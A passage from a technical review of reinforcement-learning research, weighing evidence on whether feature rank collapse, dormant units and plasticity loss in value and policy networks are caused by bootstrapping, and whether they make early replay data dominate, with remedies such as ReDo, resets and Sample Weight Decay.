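The learning rate is the most worrying confounder because it is also one of the strongest influences on an agent's score. A badly chosen learning rate could produce both low rank and poor play, even if neither caused the other. This could explain much of the relationship between the two in ReLU networks.

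The activation function has an even larger effect on rank. In DeepMind Lab, agents whose memory used tanh units did not show the late collapse. When the researchers replaced those units with ReLU, or replaced the memory with an ordinary ReLU network, srank fell to a very small value.

Preserving rank does not guarantee good performance. On Atari, a very heavily weighted CURL loss prevented rank collapse but made the agents play worse. The extra loss may have interfered with learning the values, so this result does not show that rank is unimportant.

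### A possible minimum rank

Defenders of the rank explanation can reasonably reply that an agent may need some minimum rank, which depends on its task, and that rank beyond that may make little difference. A broad sweep in which most networks are above the minimum would then find no correlation between rank and performance, even though networks below it perform very badly. Gulcehre and colleagues' own results are compatible with this, because they found poor performance only when rank was "severely low".

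Good performance must require some minimum feature rank. Suppose a DQN has no bias terms in its last layer and its ReLU features have rank exactly 1, so that $\phi(s) = c(s)\,\mathbf{u}$ with $c(s) \ge 0$. The value of action $a$ is then $c(s)\,\mathbf{w}_a^\top\mathbf{u}$, so the agent prefers the same action, the one with the largest $\mathbf{w}_a^\top\mathbf{u}$, in every state where $c(s)$ is positive.

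An srank of 1 is less serious than an exact rank of 1, because up to 1 per cent of the total singular value can lie in other directions. The small differences between actions may lie in those directions, so the agent can still play well. A minimum rank for good performance would therefore be unreliable if it were stated in terms of srank alone.

The need for a minimum rank also cannot explain all of the results for ReLU networks. If the 20% of networks with the lowest rank scored 0 and the rest scored 1, the difference in average score between networks above and below the threshold would be 0.8 at the lowest threshold in the table and only 0.21 at the highest. In both games, the actual difference was at least as large at the highest threshold as at the lowest. Either rank continued to help well above any plausible minimum, or something else, such as the learning rate, improved both rank and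 score.

Lyle and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that sufficient rank is necessary for learning but not enough on its own. The first is a plot of Rainbow's feature rank against its score on the Atari games where it does not outperform humans. Most of the games fall into two clusters. Agents in the low-rank cluster score less than half as much as a human, while those in the high-rank cluster tend to do better.

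The selection of games weakens this evidence considerably. The plot leaves out every game in which a low-rank agent could achieve a superhuman score, which would be the clearest counterexample. Each point is also a different game, and rare rewards can cause both low rank and low scores. Lyle and colleagues accept that other problems, including poor exploration, can limit a high-rank agent's performance. They also doubt that the kind of collapse InFeR prevents explains poor performance in Tennis, Solaris and Private Eye.

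Their second piece of evidence compares a single agent at different points in training, which removes the differences between games. One of the agents trained on the version of Pong without negative rewards lost almost all its feature rank and made no progress. It solved the game only after its rank recovered, as one would expect if low rank had been preventing progress.

But the agent's first rewards could have caused both the recovery in rank and the improvement in score. In this version of Pong, an agent that never scores a point receives no reward, and features can shrink towards zero when there is nothing to predict. A few lucky points would give the features something to represent before the agent's average score visibly improved. This is also a single run, which the researchers singled out as unlucky. It makes it more plausible that the agent needs a minimum rank to learn, but doesn't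 show that the recovery in rank let it learn.

Feature rank, unlike srank, falls when all the features shrink, so the Pong agent may also have needed larger features rather than more of them.

### Newer tests of rank and performance

The most direct way to look for a minimum rank is to limit the number of feature dimensions. Gulcehre and colleagues did this on Catch, a bsuite task, by giving one hidden layer only a few units. Very narrow layers hurt performance, but agents could solve the task with a small rank in the last hidden layer.

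Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, ran the experiment on a much wider range of tasks. They inserted a fixed random projection after the network's encoder, the layers that compute its features:

$$\mathbf{h} = B^\top \mathbf{z}, \qquad B^\top B = I_k$$

The encoder outputs $\mathbf{z}$, which has hundreds of dimensions, but the layers that predict values or choose actions receive only the $k$-dimensional $\mathbf{h}$. The columns of $B$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so the projection gives the $k$ directions equal weight.

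On simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, DQN matched its usual performance with two dimensions and clearly got worse or failed with one. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, PPO needed one to three dimensions. Further tests covered five full Atari games with PQN, another Q-learning agent, and four simulated robots with PPO. In every case, learning failed when $k$ was too small, recovered above a modest threshold that depended on the task, and improved little with further dimensions. For a simulated humanoid with $k = 8$, changing the encoder's width made little difference.

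This is strong evidence that there is a minimum and that it is low. Todorov and Sabatelli give a mathematical reason why it would be low. If the optimal values for $m$ actions are a linear function $\Theta\phi(s)$ of some features, a projection of those features to $k$ dimensions can still represent the values whenever $k$ is at least the rank of $\Theta$. That rank cannot exceed $m$, the number of rows in $\Theta$. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so under this assumption 18 dimensions would always be enough to represent the optimal values. The encoder could compute the value of each action and pass those numbers on.

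Kumar and colleagues' Atari agents often ended with an srank between 20 and 100, which is above this limit. If their features were inadequate, the problem was probably which directions remained, or how strong they were, rather than their number. An agent that has not yet found the optimal values may also need spare directions to represent what it learns next, and the proof does not cover that case.

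A fixed limit also differs from a collapse, because Todorov and Sabatelli's encoder can arrange its features to suit the limit from the start, while a collapsing network may lose directions it needs. Even with a fixed limit, performance depends on more than the number of dimensions. On the humanoid task, a random projection with the same $k = 8$ but without perpendicular columns led to rapidly growing features and worse performance.

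The researchers' ordinary agents learned well with fairly low effective rank. A large constant component in the features cannot explain the low rank, because the researchers subtracted the mean before measuring it. But when learning broke down, rank usually fell sharply too. In the game Phoenix, this happened when they trained a large projection instead of keeping it fixed. Low rank is therefore associated with failure, but the failure could have caused the drop in rank as easily as the reverse.

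Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, restricted the changes to the critic's weights instead. They froze a random matrix in each of the critic's main layers and trained only a low-rank addition to it. In a chain of 15 states, a fully trainable critic did best when trained on the true values, but the most restricted critic, with rank-1 additions, had the lowest error when trained on bootstrapped targets. On harder robot tasks, the restricted critics matched or outperformed ordinary ones in most cases.

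This supports the idea that a bootstrapping critic can benefit from having less freedom, but it is weak evidence about low-rank features, because the frozen matrices still have full rank. In a more relevant additional test, they removed the frozen matrices, leaving only low-rank weights. A small critic's returns dropped substantially, while a larger critic's changed much less. This is roughly what we would expect if critics need a minimum rank to perform well, although removing the matrices also changes the network's initialization.

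Other recent studies found higher rank without better performance. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, trained PPO to control walking robots and then doubled the number of passes over each batch of data. Feature rank rose by about 25 per cent in the SimBa-based networks, but reward did not improve. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of communication drones, the baseline agents kept a higher rank than the improved ones without learning better policies. The paper suggests that noise from mostly inactive units inflated the measured rank. Both studies used PPO, and Tommaselli and colleagues measured the policy network rather than the critic, so they provide little evidence about value networks.

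The best recent evidence that low rank harms performance comes from DQN. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ordinary DQN began a simplified version of Breakout with an srank of about 107 out of 128 and took 40 million steps to approach 119. A modified agent reached a high rank almost at once, and its lead in score was largest while ordinary DQN's rank was still rising. The paper says this cannot establish causality. A dozen extra dimensions seem unlikely to have made the difference, since Todorov and Sabatelli's agents needed at most three dimensions on games from the same set.

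Maheshwari and colleagues found that SAC's rank fell while its return still looked stable, and interpreted the fall as an early sign of plasticity loss. It could equally mean that the agent had more rank than it needed. Bu and colleagues' critics kept learning despite their collapse, which supports the second interpretation for at least one task.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would change the rank of a value network partway through training while changing as little else as possible. Researchers could start with several copies of a healthy agent, all with the same architecture, learning rate and data. In some copies, they would remove all but $k$ directions from the features, restore the features' overall size and adjust the last layer to keep the value estimates as close as possible to the originals. In other copies, they would change the weights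 by the same amount without changing the rank. If only the first group stopped improving, and did so below a consistent value of $k$, low rank would be harmful in itself. Removing different sets of directions would show whether it matters how many are removed or which ones.

The reverse test would try to rescue an agent that has already collapsed. Researchers could add new random features with output weights set to zero, which would raise the rank without changing any value estimate. A control agent would instead get copies of its existing features, which add just as many weights but no new directions. Freezing the added features would prevent them from helping simply by replacing dead units in the layers below. In a similar experiment, Lyle and colleagues attached random features to Rainbow and saw no improvement, but they were testing InFeR rather than trying to rescue collapsed agents.

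A penalty on rank would probably not substitute well for these direct changes. *Force without transmission* (2026) studied deep networks outside reinforcement learning whose features had collapsed. In a repeat of the experiment with ten collapsed networks, none of the added loss terms restored the rank. The gradient from one penalty was typically only 0.4 per cent as strong as the task gradient when it reached the weights. If value networks behave the same way, a penalty that fails to rescue a collapsed agent may have failed to raise its rank, in which case the result would not show whether higher rank would have helped.

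## Whether bootstrapping is needed for the loss

Deep networks outside reinforcement learning can collapse too, so value networks might lose expressivity for reasons unrelated to bootstrapping. The claim that bootstrapping causes the loss could mean that bootstrapping is necessary for it, is sufficient for it, or only worsens a problem common to neural networks. A single network that loses expressivity without bootstrapping would show that bootstrapping is not necessary, and one that bootstraps for a long time and keeps its expressivity would show that it is not sufficient. Showing that bootstrapping does not worsen the loss would require networks trained with and without it to deteriorate equally, given the same data, the same optimiser and targets that change equally.

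The answer may also depend on the measure. Kumar and colleagues' original claim was about srank in value networks. In their controls, srank fell when the networks were trained on bootstrapped targets, but not when they were trained on true values or Monte Carlo returns. A classifier that stops learning doesn't contradict that result, but it suggests that the loss in value networks may not need a separate explanation.

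### Behaviour cloning and Q-learning on the same data

Gulcehre and colleagues trained networks with the same architecture on the same Atari data, using either offline DQN or behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning to predict the action recorded in each state. Behaviour cloning uses no value estimates, so it cannot bootstrap, and its labels never change. At the default settings, srank collapsed in the DQN network but not in the network trained by behaviour cloning.

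DQN still scored higher than the clone, but score is a poor test of the features because a clone can hardly outplay the agent it copies. A more informative result is that DQN also kept a larger share of its score when the researchers shifted or rescaled the screen during play, so its lower rank did not make it more fragile.

At large learning rates, the cloned network's ReLU units also died, its srank collapsed and it played badly. Rank collapse therefore does not require bootstrapping. DQN collapsed catastrophically at lower learning rates, as one would expect if bootstrapping makes the problem worse, but the two networks differed in more than bootstrapping. Cloning also classifies actions instead of regressing on values, and it removes changing targets.

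Gulcehre and colleagues state elsewhere in the paper that the late phase of collapse occurred only with offline TD learning. The behavior-cloned network's failure looks much the same, so this claim probably holds only at ordinary learning rates.

### Two agents, one stream of data

In the tandem experiments, an active DQN agent plays and learns as usual. A passive agent with the same architecture but different initial weights trains on the same batches in the same order, and never acts. The passive agent ended with a lower srank and, in most games, a far lower score. Both agents reuse their data equally, so reuse cannot explain the difference, although Kumar and colleagues had suggested that it contributes to rank collapse. Bootstrapping cannot explain it either, since both agents bootstrap in the same way. The active agent has the advantage of trying the actions it overrates and learning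 from the results.

In a second version, Gulcehre and colleagues trained one agent for 50 million frames and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data with one of three losses. One of them, behaviour value estimation (BVE), bootstraps from the next action in the data instead of the highest-valued action.

| Loss used for the copy | Bootstrapping | srank after copying | Score after copying |
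|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | Stays flat | Collapses |
| BVE | Yes | Rises | Falls, usually less |
| Monte Carlo returns | No | Rises | Falls, usually less |

Neither bootstrapped loss lowered srank here, which is direct evidence that bootstrapping alone is not enough to lower it. The scores are harder to interpret. Even the Monte Carlo copy's score fell while its srank rose, perhaps because the copy chose actions that the original rarely took and could never correct its estimates of them. Scores fell most with Q-learning, but BVE, which also bootstraps, performed more like Monte Carlo regression. The additional drop with Q-learning therefore seems to come from bootstrapping on actions the data do not cover, as *DR3* also found.

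The paper gives two kinds of evidence for its conclusion that bootstrapping alone is "insufficient to explain the collapse". The failure of behaviour cloning is evidence that bootstrapping is not necessary. Some agents also bootstrap and keep their rank, such as the BVE copies and the DeepMind Lab agents with tanh memory, which suggests that bootstrapping is not sufficient. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that dead ReLU units, high learning rates and wrong values for untried actions turn a tolerable decline into a collapse. Kumar and colleagues could accept this and still argue that bootstrapping tends to lower rank in ordinary ReLU networks.

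### Dormant units and changing targets

Replacing bootstrapped targets with fixed ones also stops the targets from changing, so Sokar and colleagues tested changing targets without bootstrapping. They trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images and counted its dormant units, defined here as units with no activation. The share of dormant units fell during training when the labels were fixed, but rose when the researchers shuffled the labels from time to time, with a jump at each shuffle.

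Sokar and colleagues then trained DQN offline. Dormancy still grew even though the data were fixed, so drifting inputs cannot be the main cause. It fell when the network was trained on fixed random targets instead. They conclude that changing targets are the primary source of dormant units in reinforcement learning. The offline test cannot establish this alone, because fixed random targets also remove bootstrapping, but the CIFAR-10 experiment tests changing targets without bootstrapping.

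The remaining weakness is that a shuffle changes the targets much more than a refresh of the target network usually does. Small changes may be fairly harmless, judging by Kumar and colleagues' gridworld control with true values and the experiments in which Lyle, Zheng and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of labels at a time. But these experiments used different measures, and they don't establish how much change a DQN network tolerates.

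Units that went dormant mostly stayed dormant. Sokar and colleagues removed such units during training, and the agent's score did not drop. The units were evidently contributing nothing, but the agent might still have learned more with working units in their place.

To test for lasting damage, the researchers took a DQN network that had trained at a replay ratio of 1 and had many dormant units. They trained it by ordinary regression to reproduce the outputs of a well-performing agent. Its performance declined and more of its units went dormant, while a freshly initialised network improved steadily on the same task. The damage therefore persists after bootstrapping stops. The test does not show that dormancy caused the decline, because the old network also differed from the fresh one in its weights and everything else training had changed.

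### Recycling dormant units

At regular intervals, Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, finds every unit that is dormant at a chosen threshold $\tau$. It redraws each unit's incoming weights from their original distribution and sets its outgoing weights to zero. At $\tau = 0$ this leaves the network's output unchanged, because the unit contributes nothing before or immediately after the reset. Gradient descent can then put the unit to use. Most of the experiments used $\tau = 0.1$, which changes the output slightly.

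On 17 Atari games, ordinary DQN performed worse as the replay ratio rose from 0.25 to 2. With ReDo, DQN avoided this collapse and even benefited from higher ratios. The pattern was similar with 3-step targets, with a larger residual network (one with connections that skip layers) and with a version of DrQ on Atari 100k. The DQN runs lasted 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual length.

Sokar and colleagues also tested several simpler explanations for the gain:

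| Change to DQN at a replay ratio of 1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Learning rate cut to a quarter | Fewer dormant units and better scores, but worse than ReDo |
| Layers two or four times as wide | Slightly better scores, similar dormant share |
| Weight decay, or resets of the penultimate layer | Worse than ReDo |
| Recycling random units | Performance collapses |
| Recycling the most active units | Performance collapses |

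The last two rows matter most because they show that injecting fresh weights does not always help. They support the view that dormant units are spare capacity that an agent can easily recover. ReDo also keeps the bootstrapped targets, so an agent can bootstrap heavily without losing its active units, as long as something keeps reactivating those that go dormant.

### Loss of plasticity in classifiers

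Dohare and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that plasticity loss does not need bootstrapping. They trained a network on a long series of ImageNet tasks, each with two kinds of object to tell apart, such as cats and houses. Every task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. The network classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear classifier at some step sizes and worse at others.

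In another experiment they trained a residual network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 images, adding five classes at a time and keeping the old ones in the training data. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it did worse, and the gap grew until, with all 100, its accuracy was 5 per cent lower. Many units had become almost inactive, and the rank of the features, measured by nearly the same 99 per cent rule as srank, had fallen. So both symptoms that researchers had found in value networks also occur in a classifier.

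These scores come from test images, so the networks may have fitted their new tasks but generalised badly. A third experiment measured the speed of learning more directly. A network saw 60,000 images of handwritten digits once each, then the same images with their pixels rearranged, and so on for up to 800 tasks. Its accuracy on the images as they arrived improved over the first tasks and then fell steadily. Networks with 10,000 units per layer lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but still lost some.

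Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline with continual backpropagation, which resembles ReDo. Continual backpropagation ranks units by their activation multiplied by the size of their outgoing weights, and re-initialises the least useful, only about one every 200 updates in a layer of 512. It exempts new units from replacement for a period, because their outgoing weights start at zero and they would otherwise be replaced first.

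These results show that networks can lose plasticity without bootstrapping, as Lyle, Rowland and Dabney had already shown on a small scale with sequences of MNIST targets. They don't show whether bootstrapping makes the loss worse. The 2,000 ImageNet tasks took about 6 million updates, and most of Gulcehre and colleagues' offline DQN networks had collapsed after 20 million. These numbers are of similar size, but the classifier needed thousands of unrelated tasks to deteriorate, while each DQN network had one game and a fixed dataset. Bootstrapping changed the DQN networks' targets, so it could make the loss worse even if the damage comes from the changes themselves.

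### Loss of plasticity in policy networks

PPO offers a test within reinforcement learning, because its actor does not regress on value targets. Training makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and other actions less likely. The critic's estimates still help determine which actions count as better than expected, so bootstrapping can affect the actor indirectly.

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, gave the actor and the critic separate networks, so neither could damage the other's features directly. They measured rank as the number of directions that hold 99 per cent of the variance. The actor's rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight combinations of robot task and activation function. Its ability to fit random targets also declined, most sharply around the time its rank collapsed. Performance collapsed in three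 of the six games and three of the four robot tasks.

In the Atari game Phoenix, the actor collapsed while the critic's rank was still high, so a failing critic cannot explain the collapse. Almost all the units in the actor's last hidden layer had died, so its output depended only on constant bias terms, and it chose among actions nearly at random in every state. In most environments, the critic's rank fell substantially only after the policy had failed and rewards had become rarer. The exception was Gravitar, where rewards are rare from the start and the critic's rank collapsed first.

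Moalla and colleagues also found that the actor declined faster when PPO made more passes over each batch of data, much as a higher replay ratio speeds up the decline in DQN. Heavy reuse of data can therefore harm a network that has no bootstrapped regression targets of its own.

Dohare and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they used PPO to train a simulated ant. The ant's return rose for about 3 million steps and then fell, although the task had not changed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode.

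Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately changed the task between rounds of PPO training, using 100 small mazes at a time. Agents that kept their weights did worse than agents with fresh weights when each round rearranged the pixels or replaced the mazes with new ones from the same distribution. When each round added new mazes to the old ones, keeping the weights helped on the training mazes but hurt on unseen ones.

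ReDo worked less well in this setting. It reduced plasticity loss somewhat in all three conditions, but when the mazes accumulated it did worse than no intervention because it lost the benefit of earlier learning. The number of dead units correlated with poor learning, but it no longer predicted training performance once the analysis included the size of the weights. Dead units may therefore be partly a by-product of weight growth, though their number remained the only significant predictor of performance on unseen mazes.

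A policy network can also become hard to train for a reason that doesn't apply to a critic. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO agents that draw each action from a bell curve. The network sets the centre, and a separate parameter $\sigma$ sets the width, which often shrinks during training. They prove, under some conditions on the averages involved, that the expected gradient grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$ and the sharpest curvature of the loss function at least in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ drops from 0.5 to 0.05, these lower bounds rise 10-fold and 100-fold. Moalla and colleagues' Atari actors failed in the opposite way, with nearly random choices, so loss of expressivity can arise in more than one way even within PPO.

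### TD learning and weak generalisation

In one theory, bootstrapping has an effect that changing labels alone would not. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that TD learning makes a network fit the less smooth parts of the value function first, and that this leaves it with a lasting tendency to treat states separately. They call a function smooth if its value in each state is close to its expected value in the next state.

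For a tabular value function with one entry per state, a fixed policy and very small steps, the errors in the values shrink at the same rates as the features in Lyle and Rowland's model without reward. These rates are $e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda)t}$ under TD learning and $e^{-t}$ for every pattern under Monte Carlo learning. Smooth patterns have $\lambda$ near 1. The table uses $\gamma = 0.99$, and its last column shows how much an error of size 1 adds to the squared TD error.

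| Pattern | $\lambda$ | Time to halve the error, Monte Carlo | Time to halve the error, TD | Squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every state | 1 | 0.69 | 69 | 0.0001 |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| Reverses at every step | −1 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 3.96 |

An agent whose values are all too low by the same amount thus has almost no TD error to correct. TD learning is very slow on smooth patterns. It is not especially fast on most rough ones either, since it learns faster than Monte Carlo learning only where $\lambda$ is negative. The last column assumes perpendicular eigenvectors. Lyle and colleagues state that the sum of such contributions is an upper bound when the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. This is wrong, because two nearly parallel patterns can add up to more, but the rates of learning do not depend on this claim.

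Neural networks generalise best when nearby inputs have similar values. Early targets in TD learning largely lack this smoothness, and Lyle and colleagues argue that the network therefore learns to keep its updates local. In a small demonstration, they first trained networks on rapidly varying targets and then on a real value function. The networks fitted the training states but interpolated badly between them.

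To measure this in agents, they took one optimisation step on a single transition, recorded how much the value changed at each of the other sampled states, and repeated this for every transition. The update rank is the approximate rank of the matrix of these changes. It is full for a table, where each update affects one state, and 1 for a network with one adjustable weight.

In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's update rank rose during training until it exceeded that of a random network. In games where the agent received no reward, the rank stayed low. The agents bootstrap in both cases, so bootstrapping alone is not sufficient for weak generalisation, and the targets must also be non-smooth. On ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, a critic with its own network had a higher update rank early in training than networks trained with policy gradients. This fits the theory,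 but the difference could also arise because a critic and an actor learn different functions.

### Merging states and separating them

Kumar and colleagues say that bootstrapping makes the features of different states too similar, while Lyle and colleagues say that it makes the network treat states too separately. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, and in their simplest mathematical form they describe the same process. In the earlier example of repeated smoothing, the smooth pattern's multiplier grew from 1 to 10 over the rounds and the rough pattern's from 1 to 1.11. After one round, the rough pattern had reached 90 per cent of its final size and the smooth one 10 per cent. Lyle and colleagues emphasise that the rough pattern nears its final size first, while Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the smooth one eventually grows much larger.

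The measurements also differ in that srank describes the features, while update rank describes how an update on one state changes the values of others. If plain gradient descent trained only the last layer, an update on state $j$ would change the value of state $i$ in proportion to $\phi(s_i)^\top\phi(s_j)$, and the exact update rank could not exceed the rank of the features. A network with few feature dimensions can have a high update rank only because its earlier layers, or an optimiser such as Adam, change the values in other ways. Such a network could both merge states that it should distinguish and fail to generalise between states that it should treat alike.

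Timing probably also explains some of the difference. The update rank in Atari rose within the first few million frames of online play, whereas the most damaging collapses in srank came late in offline training. Games without reward had low update rank, and features also tend to collapse in those games because there is nothing to predict. Measuring both ranks on the same saved networks would show whether high update rank and low srank occur in sequence or together in the same agent.

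If early TD targets do the harm, a fresh network trained on the finished agent's outputs should generalise better than the agent itself. Lyle and colleagues found this in Atari, where the fresh networks chose more consistent actions when noise was added to the screen. In ProcGen, copying a PPO agent's policy into a fresh network improved scores on unseen levels in several games. But the copies were trained on fixed targets as well as without TD updates, so either difference could explain the gain.

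### Separating divergence from gradual loss

Bootstrapping has a clearer role when value estimates grow out of control, as SAC's did in one of the three noisy control tasks that Bordne and Biedenkapp studied. Their plasticity test adds a random offset between −1 and 1 to each of the critic's current predictions and trains the critic on the result. Plasticity is the share of the initial error that this training removes in a fixed number of steps. Large estimates don't increase the initial error, which averages about 0.5 whether the predictions are near 10 or near 10,000.

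On quadruped-run, where the estimates diverged, most of the runs that failed to learn had also lost nearly all their plasticity. Both problems may reflect the divergence. An offset of 1 is tiny compared with a diverged estimate, and a critic with such large outputs may be unable to adjust them that finely. On humanoid-walk, where the estimates did not diverge comparably, agents often failed under strong noise with only mild plasticity loss, and some failed without any noise.

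The pattern reversed on Walker-run, the easiest task. Noise in the observations left critics more plastic on average, and more plastic agents scored slightly worse. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise stopped the agents from settling on simple behaviour early. Evidently, plasticity loss does not reliably indicate poor performance across tasks, even within one algorithm.

All of these agents bootstrapped, so the study cannot show whether the gradual loss would occur without bootstrapping. The runaway growth is different because Monte Carlo returns can never exceed the largest total discounted reward the environment allows. A critic trained on them may still learn badly, but its own errors cannot push its targets higher.

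## Whether lost expressivity makes early data dominate

Loss of expressivity and overfitting to early data could be parts of the same process. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues conjectured that the loss found by Kumar, Lyle and their colleagues "amplifies the effect of first data points". They made the remark in a single clause of their discussion of related work and did not test it. They recorded the TD error and the size of the weights and gradients, but not the rank of the features. If the conjecture is right, an agent that keeps its expressivity should also depend less on its early data.

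### What the conjecture requires

The conjecture needs a chain of three steps, and a different observation would break each one.

| Step | Observation that would break it |
|---|---|
| Training on early data reduces the network's ability to learn | After early training, the network fits new targets as fast as a fresh one |
| The network then fits later data worse than early data | Its error is equally high on old and new transitions |
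| The agent's behaviour therefore keeps depending on the early data | Starting with an equally small sample of later data does just as much harm |

A network that can hardly learn may fit old transitions poorly as well as new ones, because the TD targets for old transitions also keep changing. Early data will therefore dominate only if the network keeps the patterns it learned first and is slow to add others. Unequal singular values could have this effect, because plain gradient descent is slow to learn patterns with small singular values. If early data determine which patterns have large singular values, a later value function that needs other patterns will take a long time to learn.

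Li and colleagues' experiment with shuffled fish-swim data counts against the last step, because high replay ratios did as much harm when the first transitions were a random sample of the whole run.

### Unequal replay

Early data could also have too much influence on a network that has lost no expressivity, because uniform replay samples older transitions more times in total. If an agent keeps all its data, it samples a transition stored at step $t$ about $rB\ln(T/t)$ times by step $T$, where $r$ is the replay ratio and $B$ is the batch size.

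If the buffer instead holds only the latest $M$ transitions, a transition stored at step $t \le M$ gets about $rB\ln(M/t)$ draws while the buffer fills and another $rB\,t/M$ before the agent discards it. Each transition stored after step $M$ gets $rB$ draws in total. The table uses a replay ratio of $r = 1$, a batch size of $B = 256$ and a million steps.

| Stored at step | Draws, unlimited buffer | Draws, buffer of 100,000 |
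|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,768 | 1,181 |
| 10,000 | 1,179 | 615 |
| 100,000 | 589 | 256 |
| 500,000 | 177 | 256 |

With the smaller buffer, the first thousand transitions are gone by step 101,000 and can then influence the agent only through its weights. In Nikishin and colleagues' experiments, DrQ used a buffer of this size and still gained from resets in runs of 500,000 to 2 million steps. Old transitions remaining in the buffer therefore can't be the whole explanation.

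The number of past draws also overstates the influence of old data. At each step, uniform replay samples every stored transition with equal probability, so the current loss weights them all equally. A model that always reached the minimum of that loss would not depend on which transitions had been drawn more often. Past draws matter only if the weights retain their effect, either because learning is slow or because the network has become hard to change. Unequal replay is therefore an alternative explanation to the conjecture, but lost expressivity could make its effects last longer.

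*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* examines the middle step of the chain by measuring the critic's loss on transitions of different ages. The experiment used SAC at a replay ratio of 10 on humanoid-walk. Without resets, the critic had a much higher loss than critics with resets and failed to fit its data even after millions of updates. With seven resets, the critic's loss on the newest transitions rose as training went on.

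The paper attributes this rise to overfitting to early data. Unequal replay is an unlikely cause, because a newly reset network trains equally often on all transitions collected before the reset. Recent transitions also tend to have higher errors in any agent, since the network has had less time to fit them. Better play can also produce larger values, and so larger errors.

The paper also compares ways of sampling the buffer, on four tasks with three runs each. One scheme, CUER, evens out how often transitions are sampled over the whole of training. It helped only marginally, while sampling old transitions less often helped considerably more. This suggests that training on recent data matters more than training on all data equally often. But the agents also used resets, which had already removed most of the imbalance CUER corrects.

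### The shrinking share of new data

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, analyse how much new data can influence training as the buffer grows. They use a form of fitted Q-iteration in which each episode adds one transition for every time step. If $\mu_k$ is the distribution of the data after $k$ episodes and $d_k$ that of the newest episode, then

$$\mu_k = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mu_{k-1} + \frac{1}{k}\,d_k$$

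Suppose the network fitted the previous round as well as it could. The gradient on the old data, with the old targets $y_{k-1}$, is then zero. At the start of the next round, when the targets become $y_k$, the gradient has two parts:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{d_k}\!\left[(f-y_{k-1})^2\right] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_k}\!\left[(y_{k-1}-y_k)\,\nabla f\right]$$

The first part comes from the new episode and shrinks as $1/k$. After 1,000 episodes, the newest one contributes a thousandth of the gradient it would produce alone. The second part, target drift, comes from changes in the targets across all the data.

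Wu and colleagues remove the target drift by setting the value after the end of an episode to zero. This works only for the last time step, where the target is just the reward. At earlier steps the targets still depend on estimates that change, and no factor of $1/k$ multiplies the drift. If the network's error on the new episode is 10 and $k$ is 1,000, a shift of 0.1 in all the targets contributes about ten times as much to the gradient as the new episode, assuming similar values of $\nabla f$. The drift may also fade as learning settles, but the theorem does not show this.

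A gradient can also shrink without the network losing any ability to learn. Adding a thousandth number to an average, for example, should move the average only slightly. The theorem assumes that the network finds the best fit in every round, so it describes how new data can lose influence without any loss of expressivity. All the agents in the experiments used Adam or a close variant, which largely cancels a steady reduction in gradient size.

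The paper also makes a claim about the rank of the matrix of dot products between the gradients for different inputs, which is the neural tangent kernel evaluated on the data. In a sufficiently large network with random weights, this matrix has full rank, and earlier theorems guarantee that gradient descent can fit the training data if the matrix is well-conditioned and stays stable. Each round of reinforcement learning begins from trained weights, so the guarantee no longer applies. The paper calls this a rank collapse, but it neither proves nor measures a fall in rank, and losing a guarantee of full rank does not imply one. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues did, however, find nearly low-rank matrices of this kind in networks that had lost plasticity.

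### Sample Weight Decay

The remedy, Sample Weight Decay, samples transitions in proportion to a weight that falls with their age:

$$w_i = \max\left(w_{\min},\; 1-\frac{\text{age}_i}{T_{\text{decay}}}\right)$$

In the SAC experiments, $T_{\text{decay}}$ is 80,000 steps and $w_{\min}$ is 0.1. With a million transitions in the buffer, the newest transition is about 7.6 times as likely to enter a batch as under uniform sampling, and the newest 7 per cent of the data supply 30 per cent of the draws. The method raises the share of draws that come from new data, but that share still shrinks as the buffer fills, because old transitions keep a weight of 0.1 and continue to accumulate.

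Wu and colleagues report better performance with TD3 on five robot tasks, Double DQN on three Atari games and SAC on four humanoid and dog tasks. SAC's average return on humanoid-run rose from 190 to 229. Across replay ratios of 1, 2 and 5, the gain on this task ranged from 17 to 30 per cent and was largest at 5. When they reversed the weighting to favour old transitions, the agent did worse than with uniform sampling. It also had smaller gradients and more units whose gradients were small compared with the rest of their layer. The number of such units does not test the theory well, because it would stay the same if every gradient shrank by the same factor.

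Favouring recent data could produce these gains for a simpler reason, even if the network's ability to learn never changed. Recent transitions show the states that the current policy visits, where accurate values matter most. Another theorem in the paper supports this, since it bounds the agent's shortfall from the best possible return by its errors along the paths of the current and optimal policies.

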